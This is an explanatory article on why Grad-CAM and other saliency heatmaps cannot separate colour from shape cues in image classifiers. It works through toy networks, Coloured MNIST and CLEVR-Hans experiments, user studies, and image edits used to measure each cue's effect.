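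Some researchers change the training of a network to improve its heatmaps. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, studied one such method on 3,064 brain MRI images from 233 patients. The network, a ResNet-50, classified tumours into three types. The additional training rewarded it for producing consistent Grad-CAM maps, so that flipping an image, for example, would also flip its heatmap. The training did not use the tumour outlines.

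The heatmaps then matched the tumours better. The brightest point fell inside the tumour in 36.02% of images, up from 27.24% with ordinary training. The share of the heatmap's total brightness inside the tumour rose from 11.17% to 18.01%.

The faithfulness tests gave mixed results. The insertion score improved from 0.73 to 0.78, but the deletion score worsened from 0.36 to 0.41. In a third test, which removed whole regions of similar pixels, both networks scored 0.57. The researchers split the patients into five groups and repeated the experiment with each group as the test set. The insertion and deletion scores varied by about 0.06 to 0.07 between these runs, more than either change, so neither change is convincing on its own.

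Deletion scores are also hard to compare between two networks, because the additional training may have changed how strongly the network reacts to missing pixels. A difference in scores could come from that change rather than from how faithful the heatmaps are. Akter and colleagues recommend reporting localisation and faithfulness separately.

Both networks identified more than 94% of pituitary tumours correctly, but the brightest point of the heatmap lay inside the tumour in only 7.13% of images with ordinary training and 12.67% with the additional training. The averaging error is an unlikely cause, because it doesn't arise at the last convolutional layer of a standard ResNet-50. Earlier researchers had predicted the tumour type in this dataset from information outside the tumour, including the surrounding anatomy. The heatmaps may therefore be correctly showing that the networks rely on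 evidence outside the tumour, but Akter and colleagues' tests don't establish whether they do.

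## Why can a heatmap on the digit not tell colour from shape?

Even a heatmap that marked exactly the places a network used would not show whether the network used the colour or the shape of a red 3, because both cues lie on the same pixels. Grad-CAM adds up all the channels at each position, so the finished map doesn't keep each channel's share. Three very small networks are enough to prove this.

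### Three networks with the same heatmap

The networks have 4 by 4 feature maps, on which a crude 3 covers six cells:

$$D = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The grid is too coarse to show the middle bar of the 3, but this makes no difference to the argument.

The red-ink channel is 1 at every cell that contains red ink and 0 elsewhere, whatever the digit is. The stroke channel is 1 at every cell on the stroke of a 3, whatever its colour, and 0 everywhere if the image shows another digit. A channel in a deep layer could behave like this, because the receptive field of each cell can cover the whole digit. On a red 3, both feature maps equal $D$.

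Each network averages its feature maps and multiplies the averages by learned weights, as CAM requires. For the class "3", the colour network gives the red-ink channel a weight of 8, the shape network gives the stroke channel a weight of 8, and the mixed network gives each of these channels a weight of 4.

The average of $D$ is 6/16 = 0.375, so the colour network and the shape network each have a class score of 8 × 0.375 = 3. The mixed network also has a score of 4 × 0.375 + 4 × 0.375 = 3.

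In networks of this type, Grad-CAM's channel weight is the learned weight divided by the number of cells. A learned weight of 8 becomes 0.5, and a learned weight of 4 becomes 0.25. The heatmaps are

$$L_{\text{colour}} = 0.5D, \qquad L_{\text{shape}} = 0.5D, \qquad L_{\text{mixed}} = 0.25D + 0.25D = 0.5D$$

The three maps are identical even before scaling. Each map also shows the correct locations, since its six cells add up to 3, the whole class score.

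The networks behave differently as soon as the digit changes. If the 3 is green, the red-ink channel drops to 0 and the stroke channel stays the same. If the digit is a red 7 that also covers six cells, the stroke channel drops to 0 and the red-ink channel keeps its average of 0.375. The scores for "3" are then:

| Network | Red 3 | Green 3 | Red 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Shape | 3 | 3 | 0 |
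| Mixed | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

A user who has only the red 3, its score and its heatmap can't work out which row of the table applies.

### How many networks fit one map

The mixed network splits the total weight of 8 equally between the red-ink and stroke channels, but any other split gives the red 3 the same score and heatmap. If the red-ink channel has a weight of $8t$ and the stroke channel a weight of $8(1-t)$, the red 3 has a score of 3 and a heatmap of $0.5D$ for every value of $t$, while the green 3 has a score of $3(1-t)$.

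The number $t$ can also be below 0 or above 1. With $t = 1.5$, the weights are 12 and −4, so the stroke of a 3 counts against the class "3", and the green 3 scores −1.5. With $t = -0.5$, the weights are −4 and 12, so red ink counts against the class, and the green 3 scores 4.5. The heatmap of the red 3 is the same in both cases, so it doesn't even show whether the red ink raised or lowered the score.

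Larger networks allow more such coincidences. The last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has 512 channels with 14 by 14 cells each, so Grad-CAM reduces 100,352 products of weight and activation to 196 sums. According to Achtibat and colleagues, heatmaps in general are ambiguous because they superimpose many processes inside the model.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a related result for SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Both methods give each input feature, such as a pixel, a share of the model's output. The shares must add up to the difference between the output for this input and the average output over a baseline set of reference inputs.

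In a model with a single input, for example, the input's share is the output minus the baseline average. If two such models both output 1 at the current input and average 0 over the baseline, the input's share is 1 in both, even if one model's output rises when the input increases and the other's falls.

Bilodeau and colleagues extended this to models with many inputs. They show that a sufficiently flexible class of models, such as neural networks of moderate size, contains a model with any given combination of a feature's share and behaviour near the current input. Suppose a user judges whether a model responds to a feature from the feature's share alone. The guaranteed accuracy on models that respond plus the guaranteed accuracy on models that don't is at most 1, which a coin toss also achieves.

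The theorem doesn't cover Grad-CAM, which uses no baseline. SHAP and Integrated Gradients can mislead because they depend on how the model behaves far from the current input, whereas Grad-CAM can't separate the three digit networks because it adds up channels. Bilodeau and colleagues also show that a plain gradient gives the correct answer for very small changes, but turning a digit from red to green is a large change.

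Such proofs show that misleading networks exist, not that training produces them, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks, changing one pixel at a time by up to 10% of its range. On images, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and three simpler methods performed about as well as guessing. The comparable evidence for the red 3 comes from networks trained on Coloured MNIST.

### Finer maps and other weights

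A finer grid wouldn't help tell colour from shape. If the feature maps had 28 by 28 cells, one for each pixel, the red-ink channel and the stroke channel would both be 1 at every pixel of the digit. The heatmap would have a sharper outline, but it would still have only one number per position, and the colour network and the shape network would still produce identical heatmaps.

Moving the heatmap onto the right objects doesn't show which of their properties the network uses either. *Right for the Right Concept* (Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting, 2021) used computer-generated scenes in which every image of one class contains a large cube and a large cylinder. In the training images, the large cube was always grey. The researchers then trained the network with an added penalty for any difference between its Grad-CAM maps and the outlines of the relevant objects.

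After the correction, the maps clearly marked objects, but Stammer and colleagues found that it was still unclear which properties of those objects the network used. The network's accuracy barely changed on test scenes that broke the pattern, rising from 70.34% to 70.77%, and stayed above 99% on scenes that followed it. On a larger set with seven classes, the same correction raised test accuracy from 84.50% to 89.26%. Correcting a map's location can therefore improve a network, but a network with a well-placed map may still rely on a spurious cue.

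Other ways of weighting the channels also fail on the three digit networks. The table gives the value at each of the six digit cells before scaling:

| Method | Colour | Shape | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, HiResCAM and LayerCAM | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2.29 |

With Ablation-CAM, removing the single channel in the colour network or the shape network lowers the score by 3. In the mixed network, removing either channel lowers it by 1.5, and the two weights again add up to 3.

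Grad-CAM++ gives the mixed network a higher value because its formula treats two weak channels differently from one strong one. Scaling removes this difference, so the digit has a value of 1 in all three finished maps. The unscaled value is only a clue to the number of channels, not to what they detect. A network with two stroke channels, each with a weight of 4, would also give 2.29.

No formula that uses only feature maps and gradients can distinguish the colour network from the shape network. In both networks, the active channel has the feature map $D$ and a gradient of 0.5 at every cell. The inputs to the formula are identical, so its results must be too.

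### Separate maps for red, green and blue

Grad-CAM can't directly make a separate heatmap for each of a pixel's three colour values, because the filters of the first layer have already combined them. Methods that trace importance back to the pixels can assign an importance to each colour value.

Programs often add these three values into one number per pixel. *Quantifying Explainability of Saliency Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) does this, and notes that it is unclear what the negative values offset in the sum. Keeping the colour inputs apart avoids that problem, but it doesn't separate colour from shape.

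In a pure red 3 on a black background, the red value of each pixel on the stroke shows both that there is ink and that the ink is red. Setting all the red values to zero makes the digit disappear into the background, and the scores of both the colour network and the shape network fall from 3 to 0. The green and blue values are already zero, so setting them to zero changes nothing in either network.

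Both networks therefore get bright maps for red inputs and dark maps for green and blue ones. A user could easily take the bright maps as evidence that the network relies on colour, which would be wrong for the shape network.

Plain gradients can sometimes tell colour from shape better than a heatmap can. For example, a colour filter might compute red minus half of green minus half of blue, while an ink filter adds up all three values. At a red pixel, the gradient with respect to the green value is −0.5 for the colour filter and +1 for the ink filter. The gradients differ because they measure how each filter's output would change if the pixel became very slightly greener.

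But this method fails for filters with thresholds. Suppose the colour filter gives 1 when the red value is above 128 and the green and blue values are below 128, and the ink filter gives 1 when the three values add up to more than 128. Slightly increasing the green value of a pure red pixel changes neither result, so both gradients are zero. Making the pixel pure green, however, would change the colour filter's result to 0 and leave the ink filter's at 1.

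To separate colour from shape, a user has to change the digit's colour without changing its shape, for example by replacing red (255, 0, 0) with green (0, 255, 0). *Visualizing Color-wise Saliency of Black-Box Image Classification Models* (Hatakeyama, Sakuma and colleagues, 2020) produces one map per colour in a similar way, by painting random parts of the image in set colours and running the model again. These maps contain information about colour because each one summarises the model's results on many edited images.

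### Maps for other classes

Grad-CAM can produce a map for every class, but the maps for the other digits don't distinguish the two networks either. Suppose the 7s in the training data were blue. The colour network then has a blue-ink channel for "7", and the shape network has a channel for the stroke of a 7. Neither channel responds to a red 3, so both networks produce a blank map for "7".

If two classes share a cue, the map for the second class highlights the same digit. If the 8s were a similar red to the 3s, the colour network's map for "8" would also highlight the digit. The shape network's map might too, because an 8 contains the curves of a 3.

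*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* shows a photograph of a dog for which the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same. The paper criticises showing only the map for the correct class, because this hides such similarities from users. Comparing maps for different classes can therefore reveal that a heatmap is uninformative, but if two similar maps both highlight the digit, the model could still be using its colour or its shape.

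### Looking at individual channels

Grad-CAM loses the information that distinguishes colour from shape when it adds up the channels. Before that step, the weights for the red-ink and stroke channels are 0.5 and 0 in the colour network, 0 and 0.5 in the shape network, and 0.25 and 0.25 in the mixed network. A user who had these weights and knew what the channels detect could tell the three networks apart.

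In a trained network, however, the channels have only numbers. If a list showed that channels 41 and 307 had the highest weights, someone would still have to find out what they respond to. Marcos, Lobry and Tuia (2019), in *Semantically Interpretable Activation Maps*, point out that most individual filters are hard to label meaningfully.

Achtibat and colleagues had some success applying this approach to a photograph of a Northern Flicker. They computed a separate map for each important channel and collected other images in which the same channel contributed strongly to the result. The marked parts of these images were all red for one channel and contained only black or brown eyes for another. The team concluded that colour was a very relevant cue. The red channel, which they had identified mainly with the spot on the bird's head, was also the second most important channel at a red stripe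 in the tail.

The maps of the individual channels were not enough to support this conclusion. Achtibat and colleagues added the sample images because, they say, such maps and the channels' contributions don't fully show what a channel encodes.

Sample images can fail to show which cue a channel responds to when colour and shape almost always occur together. If nearly every 3 in the collection is red and few other digits are, the strongest examples for both the red-ink channel and the stroke channel will be red 3s. The collection would need red 7s and green 3s to show the difference. A channel may also respond only to the red stroke of a 3, and to neither cue alone. A network that gave this channel a weight of 8 would produce the same heatmap as the other networks, but it would score both the green 3 and the red 7 at 0.

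Marcos and colleagues avoid the labelling problem by training a network whose channels have names from the start. Their network rates the scenic beauty of landscapes. It first produces 33 maps for attributes such as trees, clouds and still water, then calculates the rating from them with a linear formula. Its ratings were only slightly less accurate than an ordinary network's, with a typical error of 1.01 points compared with 0.987.

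The names are only as reliable as the attribute detectors, which had an average precision of 0.418 out of 1. Marcos and colleagues trained the detectors on a separate collection of images with labelled attributes. A digit network would also need such a collection, with colour and shape varying independently. If every 3 in it were red, a channel named "shape of a 3" could learn to detect red instead.

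### Clues in the pattern within the digit

The heatmap's brightness within the digit can hint at whether the network uses colour or shape. A shape network might concentrate on the parts that distinguish a 3 from similar digits, such as the gaps on the left that an 8 doesn't have. A colour network might respond evenly to all the ink, because every red pixel is equally red.

When the digit is 28 by 28 pixels and the heatmap is 7 by 7, brightness over a gap in the 3 is weak evidence that the network responded to the gap. Each heatmap cell covers a 4 by 4 block of pixels, and the gap may be only five or six pixels high. The cell's receptive field also includes the ink around the gap, so the brightness may come from that ink instead.

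A colour network can also produce an uneven map. Suppose each cell of the red-ink channel contains the proportion of red pixels in its block. A block where two strokes meet might have 12 red pixels out of 16, while a block at the thin end of a stroke might have 4. Their activations of 0.75 and 0.25 become 1 and 0.33 after scaling. The map is then brightest where the two curves of the 3 join, which makes the network seem to respond to shape even though it only measures the amount of red.

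Conversely, the shape network in the proof produces a perfectly even heatmap on the digit, because its stroke channel detects the 3 as a whole and has the same value at every cell of the digit.

The pattern would be more informative if a user could compare it with maps from similar networks known to use only colour or only shape. Without that comparison, an uneven map may suggest which test to try next, but it can't replace it.

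### Where the limit applies

A heatmap can identify a cue by its location only if no other plausible cue lies there. This holds for the snow behind a husky but not for the red 3, whose colour and shape occupy the same pixels. Stammer and colleagues make the same distinction among five earlier datasets with spurious cues. In four of them, the spurious cue is in a different place from the relevant features. Decoy-MNIST, for example, has coloured spots in the corners of its digit images. Users can correct a model trained on any of these four by changing which parts of the image it uses, but this doesn't work for the fifth, Coloured MNIST, because the colour is on the digit itself.

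A Grad-CAM map can therefore give some evidence that the network didn't use a cue in a region where the map is dark. For example, if the map is bright on the digit and dark in the corner, this is some evidence that the network didn't use a coloured spot in the corner. The reverse pattern is some evidence that it used neither the digit's colour nor its shape. Either conclusion could be wrong, because Grad-CAM can highlight the wrong place and a cell can also be dark because contributions to it cancel.

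The heatmap is more useful when the colour and shape cues overlap only partly. Suppose the upper three cells of the 3 are red and the lower three are green. The colour network's heatmap is 0.5 at the upper cells only, and the shape network's is 0.5 at all six. The mixed network's is 0.5 at the upper cells and 0.25 at the lower ones. The three heatmaps differ even after scaling, because only half of the stroke is red.

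## What happened in experiments where colour and shape coincide?

Researchers make Coloured MNIST by tinting the greyscale MNIST digits so that colour goes with the label in the training images but not in the test images. Because they know which cue they added, they can work out from a network's errors how much it relied on colour. The dataset has two common versions, and their results are easy to mix up.

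### Two ways to colour a digit

*Learning Not to Learn* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2018) gives each of the ten digits its own colour. In the training images, every 0 is reddish and every 1 is close to teal. A program picks the exact tint at random, close to the digit's average colour. For each test image, the program first picks one of the ten average colours at random, so the colour is no longer a clue to the digit.

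If the tints vary only slightly, a network can identify the training digits from either their colour or their shape. Kim and colleagues expected networks to use colour because it is simple to extract.

The researchers trained a network with four convolutional layers, then tinted all the test images with one digit's colour at a time. The network's answers depended on the tint. The 1s and 3s have similar average colours, (0, 128, 128) and (0, 149, 182), and these two tints led to similar errors. The researchers then trained another network so that its internal features did not reveal the colour. This network's answers did not follow the tint, and it was about as accurate as a network that had only processed grey digits.

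*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) divides the digits into two classes, 0 to 4 and 5 to 9. The researchers switch the label of a random 25% of the images, then colour each digit red or green. Each label has its own colour, and a digit's colour matches its final label in 80% of the images in one training set, 90% in a second and only 10% in the test set.

Because a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, a network that recognised every shape would match the label on only 75% of the images. The first two rows of this table are calculated, and the others are measured. The 85% is based on the assumption that the two training sets are the same size.

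| Network | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Uses only colour | 85% | 10% |
| Uses only shape, without errors | 75% | 75% |
| Standard training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Standard training on grey digits | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 70.8% | 66.9% |

With standard training, the network classified digits mostly by colour. Invariant risk minimisation, the method the paper proposes, favours cues that relate to the label in the same way in both training sets. It brought test accuracy close to that of the network trained on grey digits.

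In this version, colour is the better cue during training, so a network that minimises training errors should rely on it. In the ten-colour version, both cues can work equally well, so any bias towards colour comes from the network and how it learns.

The networks in *Invariant Risk Minimization* have no convolutional layers, so they have no feature maps for Grad-CAM to use. The drop in accuracy from 87.4% to 17.1% is good evidence that networks learn colour, but the experiment did not test heatmaps.

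### A zero taken for a nine

Stammer and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to a network trained on ten-colour digits. The network had two convolutional layers followed by two fully connected ones. It classified 100% of the training images correctly but only 23% of the test images.

In an example from Stammer and colleagues, the network classifies a 0 as a 9. The 0 has the colour that all the 9s had in training, and the heatmap lies on the digit. A user who didn't know how the training digits were coloured could easily blame the shape, since a 0 and a 9 both contain a closed loop. The researchers say that the heatmap shows the network focusing on the correct object, but that the reason for the error remains unclear without knowledge of the training data.

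The drop in accuracy showed that the network used colour, because the training and test digits differ systematically only in their colouring. A network that relied on shape would have kept most of its accuracy, as the network trained on grey digits did in the two-class experiment.

The test accuracy of 23% also suggests that the network did not rely on colour alone and that shape probably had some influence. A network that used only colour would be right about 10% of the time if the test colours were random, and almost never if no digit kept its training colour.

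A map from the second of two small convolutional layers can follow the digit's stroke closely, so a coarse grid doesn't explain why the heatmap was ambiguous. The published example is a single picture from a small network, but it is enough to show that a heatmap can cover the digit even when the network bases its answer on the colour.

Stammer and colleagues mention that Rieger and colleagues had earlier tried to correct such a network by penalising explanations that relied on colour. The resulting network reached only 31% on a version of the test with inverted colours.

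### Dogs, cats and faces

The same problem occurs in photographs. Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of dogs and cats by coat brightness. They then took a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet and trained it further on 10,047 pictures of bright dogs and dark cats.

This network correctly classified 74.98% of the pictures of dark dogs and bright cats, compared with 92.54% on a test set with all kinds of coats. A network that used only brightness would have misclassified almost all of them, and one that ignored brightness should have scored about the same on both sets. The network therefore seems to have used both the animal's brightness and other features, such as its shape.

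Training and testing on greyscale pictures raised the accuracy on dark dogs and bright cats only to 83.66%. Greyscale removes hue, but a white dog remains brighter than a black cat. Removing the colour from digits that differ in average brightness could leave a similar clue.

The heatmaps in the doctor and nurse experiment highlighted the face, which shows both age and gender, so they did not show which of the two mattered. Kim and colleagues also trained a network to recognise gender from portraits of women under 30 and men aged 40 or over. On older women and younger men, it was right only 59.86% of the time, so age strongly influenced its answers about gender.

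### The grey cube

The computer-generated scenes with the grey cube come from CLEVR-Hans, a dataset that Stammer and colleagues created. Each scene contains several objects that differ in shape, size, colour, material and position. The smaller version, CLEVR-Hans3, has three classes:

| Class | Rule | Spurious cue in training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A large cube and a large cylinder | The large cube is always grey |
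| 2 | A small sphere and a small metal cube | The small sphere is always metal |
| 3 | A large blue sphere and a small yellow sphere | None |

Each class has 3,000 training scenes, 750 validation scenes and 750 test scenes. The validation scenes contain the same spurious cues as the training scenes. In the test scenes, the large cube can have any colour and the small sphere can be metal or rubber.

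An ordinary convolutional network, a shortened ResNet-34, scored 99.55% on the validation scenes and 70.34% on the test scenes. Stammer and colleagues report that the grey cube was the main difficulty, while the metal sphere caused little trouble.

The measured result is very close to what we would expect if the network recognised class 1 only when the large cube was grey. CLEVR objects come in eight colours, so about one in eight large cubes in the test scenes should be grey, and such a network would be right for about 12.5% of class 1. With perfect scores on the other two classes, its average would be (12.5 + 100 + 100)/3 = 70.8%. This doesn't prove that the network followed such a strict rule, but it suggests that it relied heavily on grey.

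The metal sphere shows that a network doesn't necessarily use every available spurious cue. The sphere's material and the cube's colour each overlap with the object's shape, but the network relied much more on the colour.

The network's original Grad-CAM maps were vague, and it was unclear whether the network had learned that class 1 requires two objects. Training the network to match its maps to the outlines of the relevant objects made the maps clearer. Test accuracy rose slightly, to 70.77%, but this rise is about as large as the typical variation between training runs, which had standard deviations of 0.30 and 0.37 points. A network that detects a large grey cube can match the outlines by highlighting the cube while still relying on its grey colour.

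### Feedback on colour itself

Stammer and colleagues compared this network with a model that describes the objects before it classifies the scene. The model's first module separates the objects and lists the shape, size, colour, material and position of each. A second module predicts the class from this list. Integrated Gradients then assigns an importance to each entry, so an explanation can mark "grey" as important and "cube" as unimportant.

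This model scored 98.55% in validation but 81.71% on the test scenes, which shows that it also relied on spurious cues. This model's explanations, however, could identify those cues. The researchers then gave it the correct class rules as feedback on its explanations, and its test accuracy rose to 91.31%. When they replaced the first module's lists with the true attributes, the accuracy was nearly perfect, so most of the remaining errors probably came from that module misreading objects.

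They also tried a single rule that barred the model from using the colour grey in any scene. Accuracy on class 1 rose from 52.98% to 83.50%, but overall accuracy rose only from 81.71% to 83.26%. The overall figure weights the three classes equally, so the other two must have lost an average of about 13 points. Results varied considerably between runs, so the exact loss is uncertain, but forbidding one spurious cue didn't solve the whole problem.

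The gap between 70.77% and 91.31% reflects earlier training as well as better explanations. Stammer and colleagues had already trained the first module on the original CLEVR scenes, with labels for every object's attributes. The module could therefore tell shape from colour before the experiment began, while the ordinary network had to learn from class labels and outlines.

Comparing the attribute model with and without feedback is fairer, because both versions used the same first module. The version with feedback scored 9.6 points higher, but the researchers had also changed the learning rate. The feedback contained the correct rules, so the experiment shows that a user who already knows the rules can correct the model, not that a user could discover them from the explanations.

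### Why the outlines helped with seven classes

CLEVR-Hans7 keeps these three classes and adds four more. One requires a small cyan object in front of two red objects, and another requires three metal cylinders in the right half of the scene. Four of the seven classes have a spurious cue.

| Model | CLEVR-Hans3 test accuracy | CLEVR-Hans7 test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 70.34% | 84.50% |
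| Ordinary network, trained with outlines | 70.77% | 89.26% |
| Attribute model | 81.71% | 90.97% |
| Attribute model, trained with class rules | 91.31% | 94.96% |

This time, training the heatmaps to match the outlines improved accuracy by 4.76 points. The standard deviations between runs were 1.04 and 0.29 points, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance.

Stammer and colleagues suggest that even the ordinary network did better with seven classes because grey was a less reliable cue for class 1. A large grey cube can appear in a scene from another class, as long as the scene doesn't also contain a large cylinder, and more classes mean more such scenes.

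This may also help explain why the outlines worked. If a grey cube is no longer enough to identify class 1, detecting the cylinder becomes more useful, and the outlines show where it is. Some of the new classes also depend on the position and number of objects, which outlines can show. Both explanations are plausible, but the overall accuracy figures can't confirm either.

### What people conclude from heatmaps

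A heatmap can also affect which cues people think of. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, asked 64 people with a technical background to predict whether a VGG-16 network would recognise the cat or horse in a photograph. For each of 14 photographs, participants studied 12 similar examples and the network's output for each. They also listed two or three features they thought the network responded to.

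The researchers divided the participants into four groups. One group saw heatmaps of the examples, one saw the network's scores for different classes, one saw both, and one saw neither. The heatmaps came from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which traces a score back through the network to the pixels. The study did not include Grad-CAM.

Participants who saw heatmaps predicted 60.7% of the network's results correctly, compared with 55.1% for those who didn't (p = 0.045). Showing the scores made no significant difference. Across all groups, people predicted the result much more accurately when the network was right (79.4%) than when it missed an animal (36.7%) or detected one that wasn't there (46.9%).

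The heatmaps had a larger effect on the features people listed. Alqaraawi and colleagues separated features that a heatmap could highlight, such as ears, legs, fur and outline, from general properties such as colour, background and image quality. The first kind made up 83.9% of the features listed by people who saw heatmaps and 54.6% of those listed by people who didn't. This analysis left out two participants who had misunderstood the question.

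For horses, people who saw heatmaps mentioned the legs, tail and outline more often and colour less often. The researchers tested the overall shift for statistical significance, but not the change for colour alone. They also didn't establish whether the network used colour, so the participants who ignored it may have been right. But if heatmaps do draw attention away from colour, someone who sees one on a red 3 may not consider that the network could be using the red.

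In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations help people reject a faulty model. The 200 participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers told only some of them about possible spurious cues.

Participants saw the model's predictions, either alone or with one of three kinds of explanation. SmoothGrad, a heatmap method, averages pixel gradients over noisy copies of the image. TCAV measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept that the user defines with example images. Influence functions identify the training images that most affected a result. This study didn't include Grad-CAM either.

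These are the median ratings for models that relied on a spurious cue:

| Explanation | Not told about possible cues | Told about possible cues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |

The explanations made uninformed participants somewhat more cautious, but no uninformed group clearly rejected the faulty models. Among participants who knew about the possible cues, only the TCAV group clearly rejected them, so knowing what to look for was not enough for people who used the SmoothGrad heatmaps.

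Adebayo and colleagues also measured the heatmaps directly. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to images of one class, so that networks would learn to rely on it. They compared each heatmap with an ideal one that marked only the added cue, using a similarity measure on which 1 means identical.

In tests with hospital tags on hand X-rays, SmoothGrad maps scored 0.66 when the network relied on the tag and 0.53 when it didn't, so a heatmap that highlights the tag could easily be a false alarm.

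The tag and the stripes add something to the image, while the blur changes how the existing background looks. The blur is therefore more like a digit's colour, which is also a property of something already in the image. When networks relied on the blur in the hand X-rays, the SmoothGrad maps scored only 0.20.

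## Which tests can tell colour from shape?

Suppose every 3 is red and every 7 is blue in both the training and test images. A network that uses only colour and a network that uses only shape both classify every test digit correctly. More test images of the same kind wouldn't distinguish the two networks, because they give different answers only for blue 3s and red 7s, and the test set contains neither.

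The class scores of these digits can't show how much the network relies on colour or shape either, because a red 3 can get the same score however the network weights the two.

When colour usually but not always matches the label, only the exceptions distinguish a network that uses colour from one that uses shape. If 900 of 1,000 test digits have their usual colour, a network that uses only colour is right 90% of the time but gets all 100 exceptions wrong. Accuracy on the exceptions is therefore worth reporting separately.

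The digit network's accuracy fell from 100% to 23% on test digits with different colouring, which revealed that it relied on colour. But an accuracy figure describes a whole test set. To measure how much colour contributed to the score of one red 3, a user has to edit that image. In such an intervention, the user changes one cue, holds the others fixed and measures how the class score changes.

### Four edits to one digit

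The most direct edit is to recolour the digit. A program replaces each red pixel (255, 0, 0) with green (0, 255, 0), and each half-strength pixel at the edge of the stroke (128, 0, 0) with (0, 128, 0). This changes neither the outline nor the total of the three colour values at each pixel.

Another edit removes the colour by replacing (255, 0, 0) with (85, 85, 85), which leaves a grey 3 and keeps the sum of the three channels the same. If the training data contained no grey digits, grey is another unfamiliar colour, so the edit is not neutral.

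To test the colour without the shape, the user replaces the 3 with a blob of the same colour and area. A digit with 100 red pixels becomes a red disc with a radius of about 5.6 pixels. The area matters because a channel that detects red ink responds more strongly to more ink. A disc also has a shape and might resemble a filled-in 0, so it is safer to try blobs of several shapes.

The last edit is a control that changes neither colour nor shape, such as shifting the digit by one pixel. Class scores move a little after almost any edit, and the control measures how much. If the shift alone changes the score by 0.2 points, a change of 0.2 points after recolouring is not evidence that the model uses colour. A second useful control is to run the recolouring program but paint the digit almost the same red, which tests whether any traces the program leaves in the image affect the score.

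### Two effects and an interaction

Suppose these edits give the following scores for the class "3":

| | Red | Green |
|---|---|---|
| Shape of a 3 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| Blob | 2.2 | 0.1 |

With the shape of a 3, changing green to red raises the score by 3.0 − 0.6 = 2.4 points. With the blob, it raises the score by 2.2 − 0.1 = 2.1 points. The colour effect is the average of the two:

$$\frac{(3.0 - 0.6) + (2.2 - 0.1)}{2} = 2.25$$

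The shape effect compares the rows instead of the columns:

$$\frac{(3.0 - 2.2) + (0.6 - 0.1)}{2} = 0.65$$

Colour and shape together accounted for the whole 2.9-point difference between the red 3 and the green blob. Colour contributed about three and a half times as much as shape.

The interaction is the difference between the two differences:

$$(3.0 - 0.6) - (2.2 - 0.1) = 0.3$$

The interaction measures how much more the colour matters when the shape is also right. Calculating it from the shape differences gives the same number, 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. Here the interaction is small compared with the colour effect, so the network comes close to simply adding the two cues.

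A large interaction changes how to read the effects. These three invented networks all have a colour effect of 1.5 and a shape effect of 1.5:

| Network | Red 3 | Red blob | Green 3 | Green blob | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds the cues | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Needs both cues | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Needs either cue | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | −3 |

In the network that needs both cues, asking which one contributed more makes no sense, because neither has any effect without the other. The network for which either cue is enough is the easiest to misjudge. Its score stays at 3 when the 3 is recoloured, and also when the 3 is replaced with a red blob. A user who tried only one of these edits would wrongly conclude that the network ignored the cue that the edit removed. All four images are necessary because the score drops only for the green blob, which has neither cue.

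Testing one digit with one replacement colour is not enough for a general conclusion. If the training data linked green to the digit 5, green may lower the score for "3", so the drop from 3.0 to 0.6 could reflect both the loss of red and the addition of green. Repeating the test with many digits and several colours shows how much the result depends on the choice of digit and colour.

### When a new colour is merely unfamiliar

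Recolouring can also sharply lower the accuracy of a network that never used colour as a cue. Elavarthi, Lee and Ralescu (2023), in *On the Ability of CNNs to Extract Color-Invariant Intensity-Based Features*, trained a network on MNIST digits that were all green, so colour carried no information about the class. The network classified 99% of green test digits correctly, but only 40% when each digit was randomly coloured red, green or blue.

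About a third of those test digits were green. If the network got 99% of the green ones right, its accuracy on the red and blue ones must have been about 10%, the same as guessing. On digits painted in three horizontal bands of different colours, its accuracy was 21%.

A four-image test of this network would probably show a large interaction. A green 3 would score well, but a red 3 and a green blob would both score poorly, because green alone was never evidence of a 3. The network needs the shape, but its filters detect the shape only in green. Someone who tested only the red 3 would wrongly conclude that the network classifies digits by colour.

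A network that Elavarthi and colleagues trained on red, green and blue digits scored 98% on green digits and 97% on the banded ones. The replacement colour should therefore be one that appeared in the network's training data, ideally on digits of other classes. The green-trained network's weakness on mixed colours also depended on how it normalised activations. Its accuracy on them rose from 40% to 56% when the researchers replaced batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, with a variant called layer normalisation.

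Photographs are harder to edit than digits, since changing a bird's colour with a program tends to leave odd edges and shadows. *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (2019) uses a generative model, a network that produces images, to make the edited versions. On Coloured MNIST, the model produced each digit in 13 colours, and the resulting estimates of colour's effect were close to the true values. A 100-layer ResNet tended to depend more on colour than a simple convolutional network did. Digits are easy to generate, though. With photographs, the model might change the shape of a beak along with the colour of the feathers, and the test would then no longer separate colour from shape.

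### Texture against shape

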